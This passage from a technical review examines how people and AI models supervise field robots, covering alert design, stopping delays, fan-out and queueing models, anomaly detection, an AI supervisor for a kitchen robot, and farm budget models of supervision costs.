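The researchers compared four alert conditions, and each participant tried all of them. One used tones, with a siren for the red robot and a violin for the purple one. Another used short phrases such as "Error at red", and a third gave the same information in a full sentence. The fourth had no sound, so participants had to keep glancing at the screen.

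| Alert | Easy to diagnose and fix errors (1–7) | Overwhelming to use (1–7) | Puzzle words found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.73 |
| Full sentences | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.56 |
| Tones | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.49 |
| No sound | 3.9 | 4.6 | 1.44 |

People preferred short phrases, and the differences in ratings were statistically significant. Full sentences annoyed them by taking longer, and people who answered before a sentence ended had to repeat themselves. With tones, people had to consult a chart until they had learned the code.

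The puzzle scores are much weaker evidence. The differences in words found were not significant (p = 0.78), although the paper lists better productivity with sound among its contributions. The gap between short phrases and no sound was about two words over eight minutes. The speech recognition software also got some commands wrong, which probably made any real difference harder to detect.

Each type of failure had a single correct command, so the software could have chosen the command itself, as Kamboj and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment therefore helps show how to summon a supervisor, but it doesn't test how well a supervisor solves a difficult problem.

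### From the alert to a stopped tractor

Suppose a driverless tractor is travelling at 8 km/h (2.2 m/s) towards a fallen branch and stops only when a supervisor tells it to. The delays add up as follows.

| Step | Time taken | Time so far | Distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects the branch | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |
| Alert and picture reach the supervisor | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1.1 m |
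| Supervisor's eyes move to the warning | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 2.2 m |
| Supervisor acknowledges the warning | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 6.7 m |
| Supervisor studies the picture and decides to stop | 1.5 s | 4.5 s | 10.0 m |
| Command travels back to the tractor | 0.3 s | 4.8 s | 10.7 m |
| Brakes engage | 0.2 s | 5.0 s | 11.1 m |

The times for the supervisor to look at the warning and acknowledge it come from the tractor-cab experiment. Ezeagba found that people's eyes moved to the warning after 0.4 to 0.5 seconds and that they pressed the button about 2.5 seconds after it appeared. The 0.3 seconds for the picture comes from tests that Mann and colleagues describe, in which a riding mower sent video to a laptop 200 to 600 m away, usually with a delay of less than 0.3 seconds. The times for detection, decision, return signal and brakes are assumptions.

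The tractor travels about 11 m in the five seconds before its brakes engage, then another 1.2 m if it slows at 2 m/s². A tractor that brakes by itself as soon as its software detects the branch travels 0.9 m before the brakes engage and stops after about 2 m in all, so the machine has to be able to make an emergency stop without waiting for the supervisor.

A supervisor could save time by pressing "stop" at every warning without looking at the picture. That would still take 3.5 seconds, during which the tractor would travel almost 8 m. The tractor would also stop for every false alarm, as it would if it braked automatically.

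Watching the video constantly would not help much either. With the camera position that Folorunsho's participants preferred, the centre of the picture shows the ground 2.6 m ahead of the camera. At 8 km/h, the camera covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, about half the time people needed to acknowledge a warning. Objects further away appear smaller and nearer the top of the picture, so they are easier to miss.

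A remote supervisor cannot stop a machine in time over a poor connection. At one test site with weak mobile coverage, the video arrived up to 86 seconds late, and a tractor would travel about 190 m in that time. The machine therefore also needs to detect a lost or slow connection and stop on its own.

Once the tractor has stopped safely, a delay by the supervisor wastes working time but no longer creates danger. The supervisor can spend half a minute studying the video, a use that Nunoo's results support.

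### Taking the controls

Sometimes the supervisor will have to steer the machine around an obstacle. In 2017, Adamides, Katsanos and colleagues studied which interfaces work best for this in *HRI usability evaluation of interaction modes for a teleoperated agricultural robotic sprayer*. They field-tested a vineyard sprayer with two kinds of display (a computer screen or a headset), two camera arrangements (a single view or several) and two controllers (a keyboard or a PlayStation gamepad).

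These choices make eight combinations, and all 30 participants, who included farmers and agricultural engineers, used every one. That made 240 runs, half with the keyboard and half with the gamepad. The researchers could therefore compare the controllers across both displays and both camera arrangements. They could also check whether the effect of one choice depends on another, for example whether extra camera views help on a screen but confuse people wearing a headset.

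A companion paper, *Design and development of a semi-autonomous agricultural vineyard sprayer* (2017), reports that people rated their experience of the system positively. This is encouraging for using remote control to rescue a robot occasionally. Steering a whole job remotely saves no labour, and its main benefit is keeping the operator away from the chemicals and the machine.

### Knowing when to step in

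Most of the sprayer experiments used people with little or no farming experience, and the spoken-alert study recruited its participants at a university. Experienced supervisors might behave differently. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, although their task was unrelated to farming. Their 27 participants (11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and five experienced operators) supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels.

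Each person watched the robot in four tunnels and could intervene once in each, by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation from that moment to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot would explore.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the intermediate and experienced groups, often as soon as the robot paused or came close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to recover on its own. The robot covered significantly more ground after help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, while help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did best without any help.

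Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their competence. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators 6.8. The intermediate group averaged only 4.2, although it helped the robot more than the novices did.

Only five of the operators were experienced, and the limit of one intervention per tunnel may have encouraged patient people to save their chance, whereas on a farm they could step in again. Even so, the result suggests a problem with using intervention rates to measure how well robots perform. If new farm supervisors also step in too early, the same robot will have a higher intervention rate with a beginner than with an expert. That would be another reason to expect lower rates in trials run by a robot's own engineers.

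Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to signal when it needed help rather than leave them to judge. This would prevent many unnecessary interventions but would not help with errors that trigger no signal.

### Why better robots can make supervision harder

Supervisors may find it hard to gain experience if they rarely have to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the operator to handle the rare, difficult cases and watch the machine in between.

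Both tasks become harder as the automation improves. Operators lose skills they seldom use and have few chances to learn how the system behaves under unusual conditions. Like Fitts's group, Bainbridge warned that people who only monitor a process lose track of it and then have to take over suddenly. She pointed to research showing that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. One of her ironies is that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

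The Manitoba experiments offer some support for the argument about attention. In the comparison of seven warnings, people responded faster when they watched the sprayer continuously than when they also played a game. But Mann and colleagues report that most of those who only watched became bored, yawning, blinking a lot and shifting in their seats. People were already struggling to keep up constant watching in a short laboratory session.

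Panfilov looked for fatigue and found none. Participants did slightly better in the second session, probably because they were still learning, but the difference was not significant. This is a weak test of Bainbridge's argument because each session included only about 24 minutes of watching, with pauses between trials, and faults were too frequent for participants to get bored.

Her argument about lost skills is harder to test in a laboratory because skills fade over months, so a test would have to follow the same operators through at least one season. Simulators suit questions about mental workload, which can change within minutes. Panfilov mentions that Bashiri and Mann used one to study how automation affects the mental workload of someone operating a tractor and air seeder.

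When a tractor stops in a field, the supervisor can usually take a few minutes to understand the situation. In the industrial plants Bainbridge had in mind, a chemical process may keep getting worse while the operator works out what is happening. Her warning about sudden takeovers therefore applies less to robots that stop safely by themselves, but her warning about attention applies fully to silent errors, such as a blocked nozzle on a sprayer that keeps going.

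Lack of practice will probably also affect some supervisors more than others. A farmer who supervises a robot in the morning and drives a tractor in the afternoon keeps using their driving skills, but someone in a commercial control centre may never drive the machines and would need occasional practice on difficult cases.

### What short sessions cannot show about a 12-hour shift

Panfilov's participants each faced about 130 faults in 48 minutes of watching. During spraying or harvest, a supervisor may be on duty for 12 hours, and if a field robot needed help once an hour, the supervisor would take eleven such shifts to encounter as many faults. The experiments measure how well people detect faults when they expect one at any moment. Detection is likely to be worse after three quiet hours in the middle of the night.

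Conditions are also easier in a laboratory. Nunoo notes that participants did not have to deal with bad weather, dropped connections or competing farm work, and that fatigue and trust might change over longer periods. A supervisor who has seen a robot work perfectly for a week may trust it enough to stop checking it, while one who has seen it fail may check so often that the robot saves little labour.

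Researchers could test whether supervisors miss more faults late in a shift by staging faults during real shifts. Suppose supervisors catch 80% of faults in the first four hours of a shift and 60% in the last four. Researchers would need about 80 faults in each period to detect that drop reliably. At one staged fault an hour, this would take 20 shifts, which is feasible within a season if several farms take part. Some of the faults would have to trigger no alert, since noticing those depends most on the supervisor's attention.

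The tractor-cab experiment also differed from farm work in that it had no false alarms. Every warning signalled a fault that the researchers had introduced, so people had good reason to respond to all of them. On a farm, where most stops may be needless, supervisors have less reason to hurry. The 2.5 seconds that people took to acknowledge a warning is therefore probably close to the best that can be expected on a farm, even from a supervisor who is awake, near the screen and wearing the wristband.

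## Models and simulations of one person supervising several robots

If a robot needs six minutes of help every hour, its supervisor could use the other 54 to help more robots. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep working. Measuring fan-out in real fields would take a large fleet and a long season, so most estimates come from formulas and simulations.

### The fan-out formula

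Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. If n is the neglect time and h the time a person spends helping, each robot goes through a cycle that lasts n + h and occupies the supervisor for h of it. One robot therefore uses h ÷ (n + h) of the supervisor's time, and the number of robots that fill it completely is

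fan-out = (n + h) ÷ h = n ÷ h + 1

If each robot has 54 minutes of neglect time and then needs six minutes of help, it uses 10% of the supervisor's time, so the fan-out is ten. At any moment nine robots are working and the supervisor is helping the tenth.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) instead divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time includes any period when the robot keeps working while the person deals with it. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive only one car. If a field robot stands still during a rescue, its activity time equals its neglect time. The result is then 54 ÷ 6, or nine, because this version doesn't count the robot being helped.

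Neglect time is hard to measure accurately. Olsen and Wood first estimated it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. This overestimated how long users left the robots alone, because users redirected robots they saw heading for trouble and gave short, easy goals to robots they did not trust. A farmer who calculated fan-out from the distance between failures in a field trial would probably overestimate neglect time in the same way.

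Help time also tends to increase with fleet size. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two parts take longer with ten robots than with one. If the extra time raises help time from six minutes to eight, fan-out falls from ten robots to fewer than eight.

A higher fan-out does not necessarily mean more work gets done, either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If the robots in the example drove at half speed and failed just as often per metre, they would run for 108 minutes between failures and the fan-out would rise to 19. But 18 robots working at half speed cover only as much ground as nine at full speed, and the farmer would have to buy nine more machines.

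Designers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a way to control groups of inspection drones, used it to choose fleet sizes. In pilot studies, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these interventions were take-offs after charging, which took the operator around five seconds each. Manual control took 38 seconds and replanning a route took 51. These figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

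### When robots fail at random

The formula assumes that each robot stops just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. Real failures come at irregular times, so two or three robots may stop together and then none for half an hour. The supervisor cannot use that idle time to deal with later failures.

A standard model from queueing theory, the finite-source queue, covers this case. It has a fixed number of robots, N, and one supervisor who helps them one at a time. Both the running time before a failure and the help time vary randomly around their averages, following exponential distributions. For the running time, this means that a robot is equally likely to fail in the next minute whether someone restarted it a moment ago or an hour ago. The share of time when no robot needs help is then

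P₀ = 1 ÷ Σ [N! ÷ (N − k)!] × (h ÷ n)ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N

The supervisor is busy for the remaining 1 − P₀ of the time. The average number of robots at work is (n ÷ h) × (1 − P₀). The table uses the same averages as before, 54 minutes of running and 6 minutes of help.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Robots working on average | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | None |
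| 5 | 48% | 4.3 | 3 min |
| 8 | 71% | 6.4 | 8 min |
| 10 | 83% | 7.5 | 12 min |
| 12 | 92% | 8.3 | 19 min |
| 15 | 98% | 8.8 | 32 min |

With ten robots, only about 7.5 are working on average instead of nine, although the supervisor is idle 17% of the time. A stopped robot waits for help twice as long as the help takes. Adding five robots puts only 1.3 more to work, because the rest wait in the queue. The best fleet size therefore depends on what an idle robot costs per hour compared with the supervisor, and it may be well below the fan-out. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that operators may do better below their maximum capacity.

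*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator helping ten robots as they learn to handle objects such as a test tube and a brush would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long robots may wait. In the queue model, though, a robot waits on average about a third as long as the help takes when the operator is busy 31% of the time, so waiting is a minor problem at these loads.

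The queue model is probably still too favourable for a farm, because it treats failures as independent. Ten robots in one field are exposed to the same rain and low sun, so several are likely to stop at once. Variation in how long each rescue takes matters less. If every rescue took exactly six minutes, robots would wait somewhat less than in the table.

Walking has a larger effect, because the supervisor can do nothing else on the way to a robot, so the model adds walking time to the help time. If the supervisor of ten robots walks for three minutes to each rescue, the average number of robots working falls from 7.5 to 5.7. With six minutes, it falls to 4.5, and the supervisor is busy 99% of the time. Driving between robots would recover part of this loss, and helping remotely through a screen would avoid it when nobody has to touch the machine.

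The maize robot CropFollow goes about 13.5 minutes between interventions, and each rescue takes nearly eight minutes, so the fan-out formula gives 2.8 robots per person. In the queue model, if one person looked after three such robots, about 1.5 of them would be working on average.

### Choosing which robot to help first

Adding a fixed walking time to every rescue can overestimate the time a supervisor spends walking, because one trip can serve several waiting robots. The length of that trip depends on the order in which the supervisor visits them. Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, wrote an algorithm that chooses the order for robots that need help in person.

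One model represents the farm as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points are the supervisor, the control centre where the supervisor rests, and each of the robots. Each line has a weight based on the travel time between its ends. The reward for rescuing a stopped robot is the distance it is expected to travel before it fails again. A working robot has a reward of zero. A good tour collects large rewards for little travel, and later rewards count for less.

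A simple example, which ignores the reduced weight for later rewards, shows why the supervisor should plan a whole tour. Suppose a minute of the supervisor's time is worth 20 m of robot travel. Robot A has a reward of 150 m and is four minutes to the west. Robot B has a reward of 100 m and is three minutes to the east, and robot C, also with a reward of 100 m, is one minute beyond B. A round trip to A takes eight minutes, worth 160 m, which is more than A's reward, and neither B nor C justifies a trip alone. But a trip to both B and C also takes eight minutes and has a total reward of 200 m, so the supervisor should go east. Robot A has to wait until another robot stops near it or its work becomes more valuable.

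Finding the best tour exactly is impractical because the rewards and travel times change as the robots move. At each time step, the algorithm instead treats them as fixed, solves the resulting variant of the profitable tour problem, and sends the supervisor towards the first robot on the best tour. It also penalizes visiting a robot that is nearly finished before one that has far to go, since the job ends only when every robot has arrived.

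The paper proves a limit on the error that freezing causes. The limit grows with the number of robots and with how fast rewards and travel times change. It is loose in practice, because a robot's reward jumps from zero to its full value when the robot fails.

Ji and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated farm with five fields, whose patterns of difficult ground imitated typical weed patches. Each field was a grid, and a robot entering a cell failed with a probability that depended on the cell. That probability ranged from 1% to 20% for the least reliable robots and from 0% to 15% for the most reliable. The robots and the supervisor moved one cell per time step and could change rows only at the ends of rows. The researchers ran every method ten times for each combination of field, reliability and fleet size.

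They compared the planned tour with four simpler rules. Three of these sent the supervisor to the robot with the highest reward after subtracting travel cost, the robot with furthest to go, or the nearest robot. The fourth used the Gittins index, which here divides a robot's discounted reward by a discounted measure of the time needed to reach it. The table gives the average number of time steps needed to finish the whole job.

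| Fleet and reliability | Highest reward | Furthest to go | Nearest | Gittins index | Planned tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 robots, low | 1,272 | 1,097 | 1,060 | 1,077 | **1,043** |
| 6 robots, low | 1,190 | 1,010 | 929 | 967 | **906** |
| 9 robots, low | 1,050 | 987 | 858 | 849 | **816** |
| 6 robots, medium | 1,036 | 869 | 826 | 818 | **788** |
| 6 robots, high | 760 | 666 | 662 | 660 | **626** |

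The planned tour was fastest every time, but it beat the best simple rule by only 2% to 5%. It usually also saved the supervisor a little working time, counted as time away from the control centre. With nine robots, the supervisor worked 806 steps under the planned tour and 834 under the Gittins rule. The exception was the fleet of four, where the planned tour took 1,017 steps of human work and going to the nearest robot took 1,012. A farmer without the software could therefore go to the nearest stopped robot and lose little time. Going to the robot with the highest reward was much worse. With six unreliable robots, it took 28% longer than going to the nearest.

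Robots also waited longer for help under the planned tour than under the nearest-robot or Gittins rules. They covered more of the field in the first half of the job under those two rules, but the planned tour overtook both later. If rain might stop work early, a grower could reasonably prefer the faster start.

Increasing the fleet from four robots to nine cut the completion time by only 22%, compared with the 56% expected if there were no delays. The supervisor was away from the control centre for 96% to 99% of the time in all the planned-tour results, so even four robots kept one person almost constantly occupied. In such a fleet, making the robots more reliable reduces the completion time more than planning better routes does. With six robots, moving from low to high reliability cut it by 31%.

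The algorithm takes 24 milliseconds for nine robots, which is fast enough for field use, but its worst-case time grows steeply with fleet size. It needs a map of where robots are likely to fail, which Ji and colleagues suggest making from aerial surveys of weeds and terrain. A poor map would give wrong rewards and could reduce or remove the algorithm's small advantage over simpler rules.

### Warning before a failure

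A supervisor can plan a better trip if the robot reports what is wrong. Ji, Vuppala and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments*, trained a neural network to classify a small robot's situation from its laser scanner and wheel speeds. The data came from TerraSentia robots in maize and sorghum. The network had four classes, each with its own response:

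| Situation | Response | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | Carry on | 99% |
| Collision with the crop row | Reverse and plan a new path | 82% |
| Obstacle the robot can drive over | Apply more power | 88% |
| Obstacle the robot cannot pass | Call for help | 58% |

The network was worst at recognising impassable obstacles, the one situation that needs a person. It mistook about 20% of them for row collisions and 21% for obstacles the robot could drive over. The researchers suggest treating both kinds of obstacle alike, so that the robot first tries more power and calls for help if that fails. With the two kinds merged, the network recognised 84% of obstacles. The remaining risk is to the crop, because the network also mistook 18% of row collisions for obstacles, and the robot would then push harder into the plants.

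Even 99% accuracy in normal driving can produce many false alarms. A robot that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a 1% error rate would produce 360 false readings an hour. Software can ignore isolated errors by raising an alarm only after several in a row, but a leaf hanging over a sensor can cause errors for seconds at a time.

The 2020 network also recognises a failure only once it has begun. *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes PAAD, a network that predicts failures over the next 1.8 metres of driving. It receives the camera image, the laser readings and the robot's planned path, drawn as a line in the camera's view. It needs the path to predict failures because the same view of a maize row can be safe if the robot is about to drive straight and dangerous if it is about to turn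 left.

PAAD first combines the camera and laser data, and can give more weight to whichever sensor has the clearer view. It then adds the path and estimates the probability of failure at each of ten points along it. The software averages these probabilities, giving nearer points more weight, and raises an alarm when the result exceeds 0.5 three times in a row.

The developers tested PAAD on recordings from 1.3 km of driving, during which people intervened 11 times. They compared it with a simple laser rule and two other neural networks.

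| Method | Ordinary field: failures detected | Ordinary field: false alarms | Weedy field: failures detected | Weedy field: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser rule | 2 of 3 | 10 | 2 of 8 | More than 40 |
| Camera network | 3 of 3 | 20 | 8 of 8 | More than 40 |
| Camera and laser network (NMFNet) | 3 of 3 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 19 |
| PAAD | 3 of 3 | 1 | 7 of 8 | 8 |

PAAD did at least as well as the laser rule and NMFNet at both catching failures and avoiding false alarms. In the weedy field, the camera network caught one more failure than PAAD but raised at least 33 more false alarms. If a person needs 15 seconds to dismiss each false alarm, the extra ones take over eight minutes, slightly longer than walking out to rescue the robot. The camera network would be worth using there only if a missed failure also caused serious damage.

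In the weedy field, even PAAD raised eight false alarms and seven true ones. Eight false alarms in 550 m is about 31 an hour at 0.6 m/s, the robot's speed in the main data set. In the ordinary field the rate was about three an hour. A supervisor with ten robots in weedy maize would get a false alarm about every 12 seconds, so the robots would have to handle most alarms themselves, perhaps by stopping to check again.

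The robots would have to stop by themselves, because people in the tractor-cab experiment took nearly three seconds to acknowledge a warning, and the robot covers 1.8 m in three seconds. The PAAD test used recordings, so it could not show whether stopping at an alarm would have prevented the failure. With only 11 failures, the difference between catching ten and catching 11 could easily be due to chance.

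### Fault detection in a tractor fleet

Larger machines can use a simpler method, comparing what they are doing with what they should be doing. Conesa-Muñoz, Gonzalez-de-Soto and colleagues (2015) built such a system for the tractors of RHEA, a European project on robot fleets for farming, and described it in *Distributed Multi-Level Supervision to Effectively Monitor the Operations of a Fleet*.

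Software on each tractor handles urgent faults in that tractor's equipment. A computer at the base station compares every tractor's position, speed and nozzle settings with the plan, and checks for problems that involve more than one machine. The operator receives alarms from both and can take control. The design allows the base computer to hold back minor alarms. For example, a burner that kills weeds with flame may repeatedly go out in the wind and relight itself, so the operator needs an alarm only if it stays out.

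The researchers tested one tractor on a plot about 42 metres square, with white lines painted on the ground to represent weed patches. The system raised many alarms when it allowed speed to differ from the plan by only 0.5 km/h, because the tractor could not hold its speed that closely. It raised fewer with tolerances of 1 and 1.5 km/h. The system also raised an alarm whenever the nozzles opened or closed, because it checked them every quarter of a second and they took longer than that to respond. The developers proposed allowing for the nozzles' delay and filtering repeated alarms.

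This method can catch some silent errors, such as a nozzle valve that stays shut over a weed patch, but only if the robot has a sensor for the fault. A valve's sensor can show that it is open while dirt blocks the nozzle below it, and comparison with the plan can't show whether the weeds died.

In a second test, two tractors worked side by side and turned on the same headland. The base computer repeatedly projected both tractors' positions forward along their planned routes, with a safety margin around each. When the projected areas overlapped, it paused one tractor until ten seconds after the way was clear. It predicted six collisions and prevented all of them without the operator's help, although in some cases the tractors might only have entered each other's safety margins.

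One tractor turned more slowly than planned, but the computer kept predicting its movements from the planned speed, so during one turn it released the waiting tractor too early and had to pause it again. Predictions based on measured speed would probably have avoided this. Collisions between the fleet's own tractors are the easiest kind to predict because the computer has both routes in advance, whereas it has no route for a person or a cow.

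### AI models as supervisors

Rules like RHEA's cover only faults that a programmer has listed. For several years researchers have also been testing whether general AI models, which can interpret camera images and written instructions, can monitor and correct robots. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, RoboHarness-Zero, in *Body and Soul*. They tested it in November 2026 on simulated kitchen tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about farm work.

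An AI model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, controls the robot's movements, and a second model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, supervises it. About every eight seconds of robot motion, the supervisor checks the camera images and judges whether the current step has progressed. If it has, the supervisor leaves the robot alone. If the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, the supervisor first rewords the instruction, for instance by naming the colour of the tool to pick up. After two failed physical attempts, the supervisor can move the arm itself for a limited time before handing control back.

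The robot succeeded in 115 of 200 scenes alone and in 141 with the supervisor. With supervision, it completed 37 of the 85 scenes it had failed alone, and its success rate in those scenes depended on how it had originally failed.

| Why the robot failed alone | Rescued | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong target | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Lost track of the order or progress of steps | 5 of 9 | 56% |
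| Failed physically at a task it sometimes completes | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Failed physically at a task it had never completed | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Cause unclear | 2 of 6 | 33% |

The supervising model was most useful when the robot had the necessary skill but had lost track of the task or fumbled a movement. The model could seldom make up for a missing skill. Some rescues were luck, because a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. The robot completed 17 of the 85 failed scenes when it simply received the original instruction again at regular intervals, without a supervising model.

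The supervised robot also failed in 11 scenes that it had completed alone. In three of these, the supervisor took over, missed a grasp and left the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. In another, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. Shen and colleagues caution that these failures cannot be firmly attributed to the supervisor, since the robot also failed all 11 scenes when it got only the repeated instruction.

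The better the robot, the more such losses matter. If a robot succeeds in a share b of its tasks alone, and the supervisor preserves a share r of those successes and rescues a share s of the failures, the new success rate is

b × r + (1 − b) × s

Here the supervisor preserved 90% of the successes and rescued 44% of the failures. At those rates, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time alone would drop to 88% under supervision. To keep that robot at 95%, the supervisor would have to preserve about 98% of its successes while rescuing the same share of failures. In tests with four weaker robot models, the supervisor did preserve 98% of successes (58 of 59), but it rescued only 18 of 141 failures.

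Shen and colleagues identify physical recovery as the main bottleneck. They also cite a 2026 study in which Soddy and colleagues predicted a robot model's failures early, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably improved its success. Better warnings therefore help little unless the robot or its supervisor can act on them.

On a farm, an AI supervisor would probably handle the easier calls and leave the harder ones to a person. Suppose it resolved half the calls from the ten robots in the queue example, and the average help time for the remaining calls rose from six minutes to eight. Each robot would then need a person every 108 minutes instead of every 54. If the AI took no time to resolve its calls, an average of about 8.6 robots would be working instead of 7.5, and the person would be busy 64% of the time instead of 83%.

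Some farm projects use AI models earlier, to turn a farmer's request into a plan. In *Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture* (2025), a language model converts a written goal into steps that an orchard robot can carry out without an internet connection. The model performed poorly on tasks that required spatial awareness or optimisation within limits. *One For All* (2025) extends this to several robots and has the model assign the job to one of them. The researchers checked by hand whether each plan matched the request, and a farmer would presumably have to do the same.

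*As You Wish* (2026) automates part of that check. A second language model translates the request into rules in formal logic, and a program tests whether the plan satisfies them. For example, a rule might require the sprayer to be off outside the crop rows. A wrong plan could still pass if both models misread the request in the same way. The test also cannot detect an irrigation pipe that someone left in the lane after the model made the plan.

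*IMAC-AgriVLN* (2026) comes closer to supervising a farm robot while it drives. It builds on *AgriVLN* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a method in which a robot follows written directions by splitting them into smaller tasks. The 2026 version adds an AI model that compares the directions with the view from the robot's front camera and tries to correct any mistakes in them. This raised the success rate from 10% to 14%, so the robot still needs a person on most of the remaining trips. The average navigation error fell only from 4.81 m to 4.79 m.

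## Farm budget models of how much supervision pays

Economists use budget models of whole farms to study whether field robots are profitable, counting supervision as hours that somebody could have spent on other work. In these models, robots can be profitable when supervision takes about 10% of machine time, or six minutes an hour. Even with that little supervision, a robot can lose money if it costs more than the labour it saves. Nobody has measured how much of a robot's machine time needs supervision on ordinary farms.

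### How a linear programme plans a farm

A linear programme finds the most profitable plan when costs, returns and the use of resources all grow in proportion to the area of each crop. Lowenberg-DeBoer, Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms*, used one to plan English farms growing wheat, barley and oilseed rape. The programme can be written as

maximise c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + … + cₙXₙ

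subject to aᵢ₁X₁ + aᵢ₂X₂ + … + aᵢₙXₙ ≤ bᵢ for each resource i, with no X below zero

Each X is the area given to one way of growing crops, such as a wheat and rape rotation with particular planting and harvest months. Its c is the gross margin per hectare, which is sales minus costs such as seed and fertiliser. Each a is the amount of a resource that one hectare uses, and b is the amount the farm has. The resources include land, cash, and each month's labour and machine hours.

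The programme determines the crops, their timing and the amount of hired labour. To choose the machines, the economists solved the programme separately for each of four sets of equipment, subtracted the cost of owning each set, and compared the results.

The models count supervision as labour. An ordinary tractor needs a driver for every hour it works, while a robot needs a person for only a fraction of each hour, called the supervision share. The English model assumes 19 days fit for field work in October. A driver working ten hours a day could run a tractor for 190 hours, and a robot working 22 hours a day could run for 418. At a supervision share of 10%, the robot would need 42 hours of the person's time. At 50% it would need 209 hours, more than the person has, so it could run for only 380. Above a share of about 45%, the person's available hours limit the work more than the robot's do.

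The model adds up labour by the month, so an hour available at noon can cover a rescue at three in the morning. A real farm would need somebody on call at night, or it would lose working time whenever a robot stopped after dark. The 22-hour day therefore probably overstates the benefit of the robots.

### Hands Free Hectare

The costs and working rates of the English robots came from a trial in Shropshire. In October 2016, engineers at Harper Adams University and the company Precision Decisions set out to grow cereals on one hectare with no drivers on the machines and no agronomists in the field. They bought ordinary farm machines, including a combine harvester more than 25 years old, and steered them with an autopilot designed for drones. The budget was under £200,000, according to Harper Adams University's *The Hands Free Hectare project* (2019).

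The team harvested 4.5 tonnes of spring barley in 2017 and 6.5 tonnes of winter wheat in 2018. Drilling misses fell from 2.82% for the barley to 0.35% for the wheat. The team abandoned its first attempt to sow the wheat because the tractor slipped in heavy rain and could not keep to straight lines.

*Hands Free Hectare* (Franklin, Gill and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team improved its chances by choosing a flat, rectangular field. A successor project, Hands Free Farm, covered several fields and a wider range of crops, and the work continued until 2022.

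Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues also took the 10% supervision share from the project team's experience. They noted that two Swedish studies had used the same figure, but it was an assumption in those studies too, so the studies don't confirm it.

### Where the savings come from

The table gives the English results at 10% supervision. For ordinary machines, it uses the cheapest of the three conventional sets at each farm size. Working days include those of both the farmer and hired workers.

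| Farm size | Wheat cost per tonne, ordinary machines | Wheat cost per tonne, robots | Days of human work a year, ordinary machines | Days of human work a year, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 ha | £168 | £140 | 79 | 26 |
| 159 ha | £150 | £125 | 190 | 62 |
| 284 ha | £136 | £122 | 120 | 112 |
| 500 ha | £131 | £118 | 122 | 197 |

Robots produce cheaper wheat on every farm, but on the largest one they need more human work than conventional machines do. The cheapest conventional set there includes a 221 kW tractor, while the robots have 28 kW tractors that take up to five times as long. Supervising the robots for 10% of that time can take longer than the faster machine needs to do the work. Robots still make wheat cheaper on the large farm because three sets of them cost about £273,000, against £723,500 for the large conventional set.

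Hauling grain also takes more labour than supervision does. On the 284 ha farm, hauling takes 45% of the farmer's working time and all of the hired labour, or about 78 of the 112 days. Halving the supervision share to 5% would save only about 13 days a year, so a driverless grain trailer might be a better investment than a more reliable tractor.

The comparison assumes that robots and ordinary machines get the same yields, 9.1 tonnes of wheat per hectare. The Hands Free Hectare's wheat was sown late and yielded 6.5 tonnes. Robots would probably do better with timely sowing, but a yield loss of only 10% would cancel their advantage on the 500-hectare farm.

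### The cost per hectare at two supervision shares

The cost of supervising a robot is

labour cost per hectare = machine hours per hectare × supervision share × hourly pay

The model's results imply about eight machine hours per hectare a year. On the smallest farm, the same small machines need 79 days of human work when people drive them and 26 when they run as robots. The 53 days saved equal 90% of the machine time, so the machines work for about 59 days, or 470 hours, on 59 hectares of crops.

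In the model, the farmer's work is worth £64,768 a year, or about £37 an hour over 220 eight-hour days. At a 10% share, supervision costs about £30 a hectare (8 hours × 0.1 × £37). At 100%, it costs £296. With a yield of 9.1 tonnes of wheat a hectare, the difference between the two shares is about £29 a tonne, which is roughly equal to the whole advantage of robots on the smallest farm.

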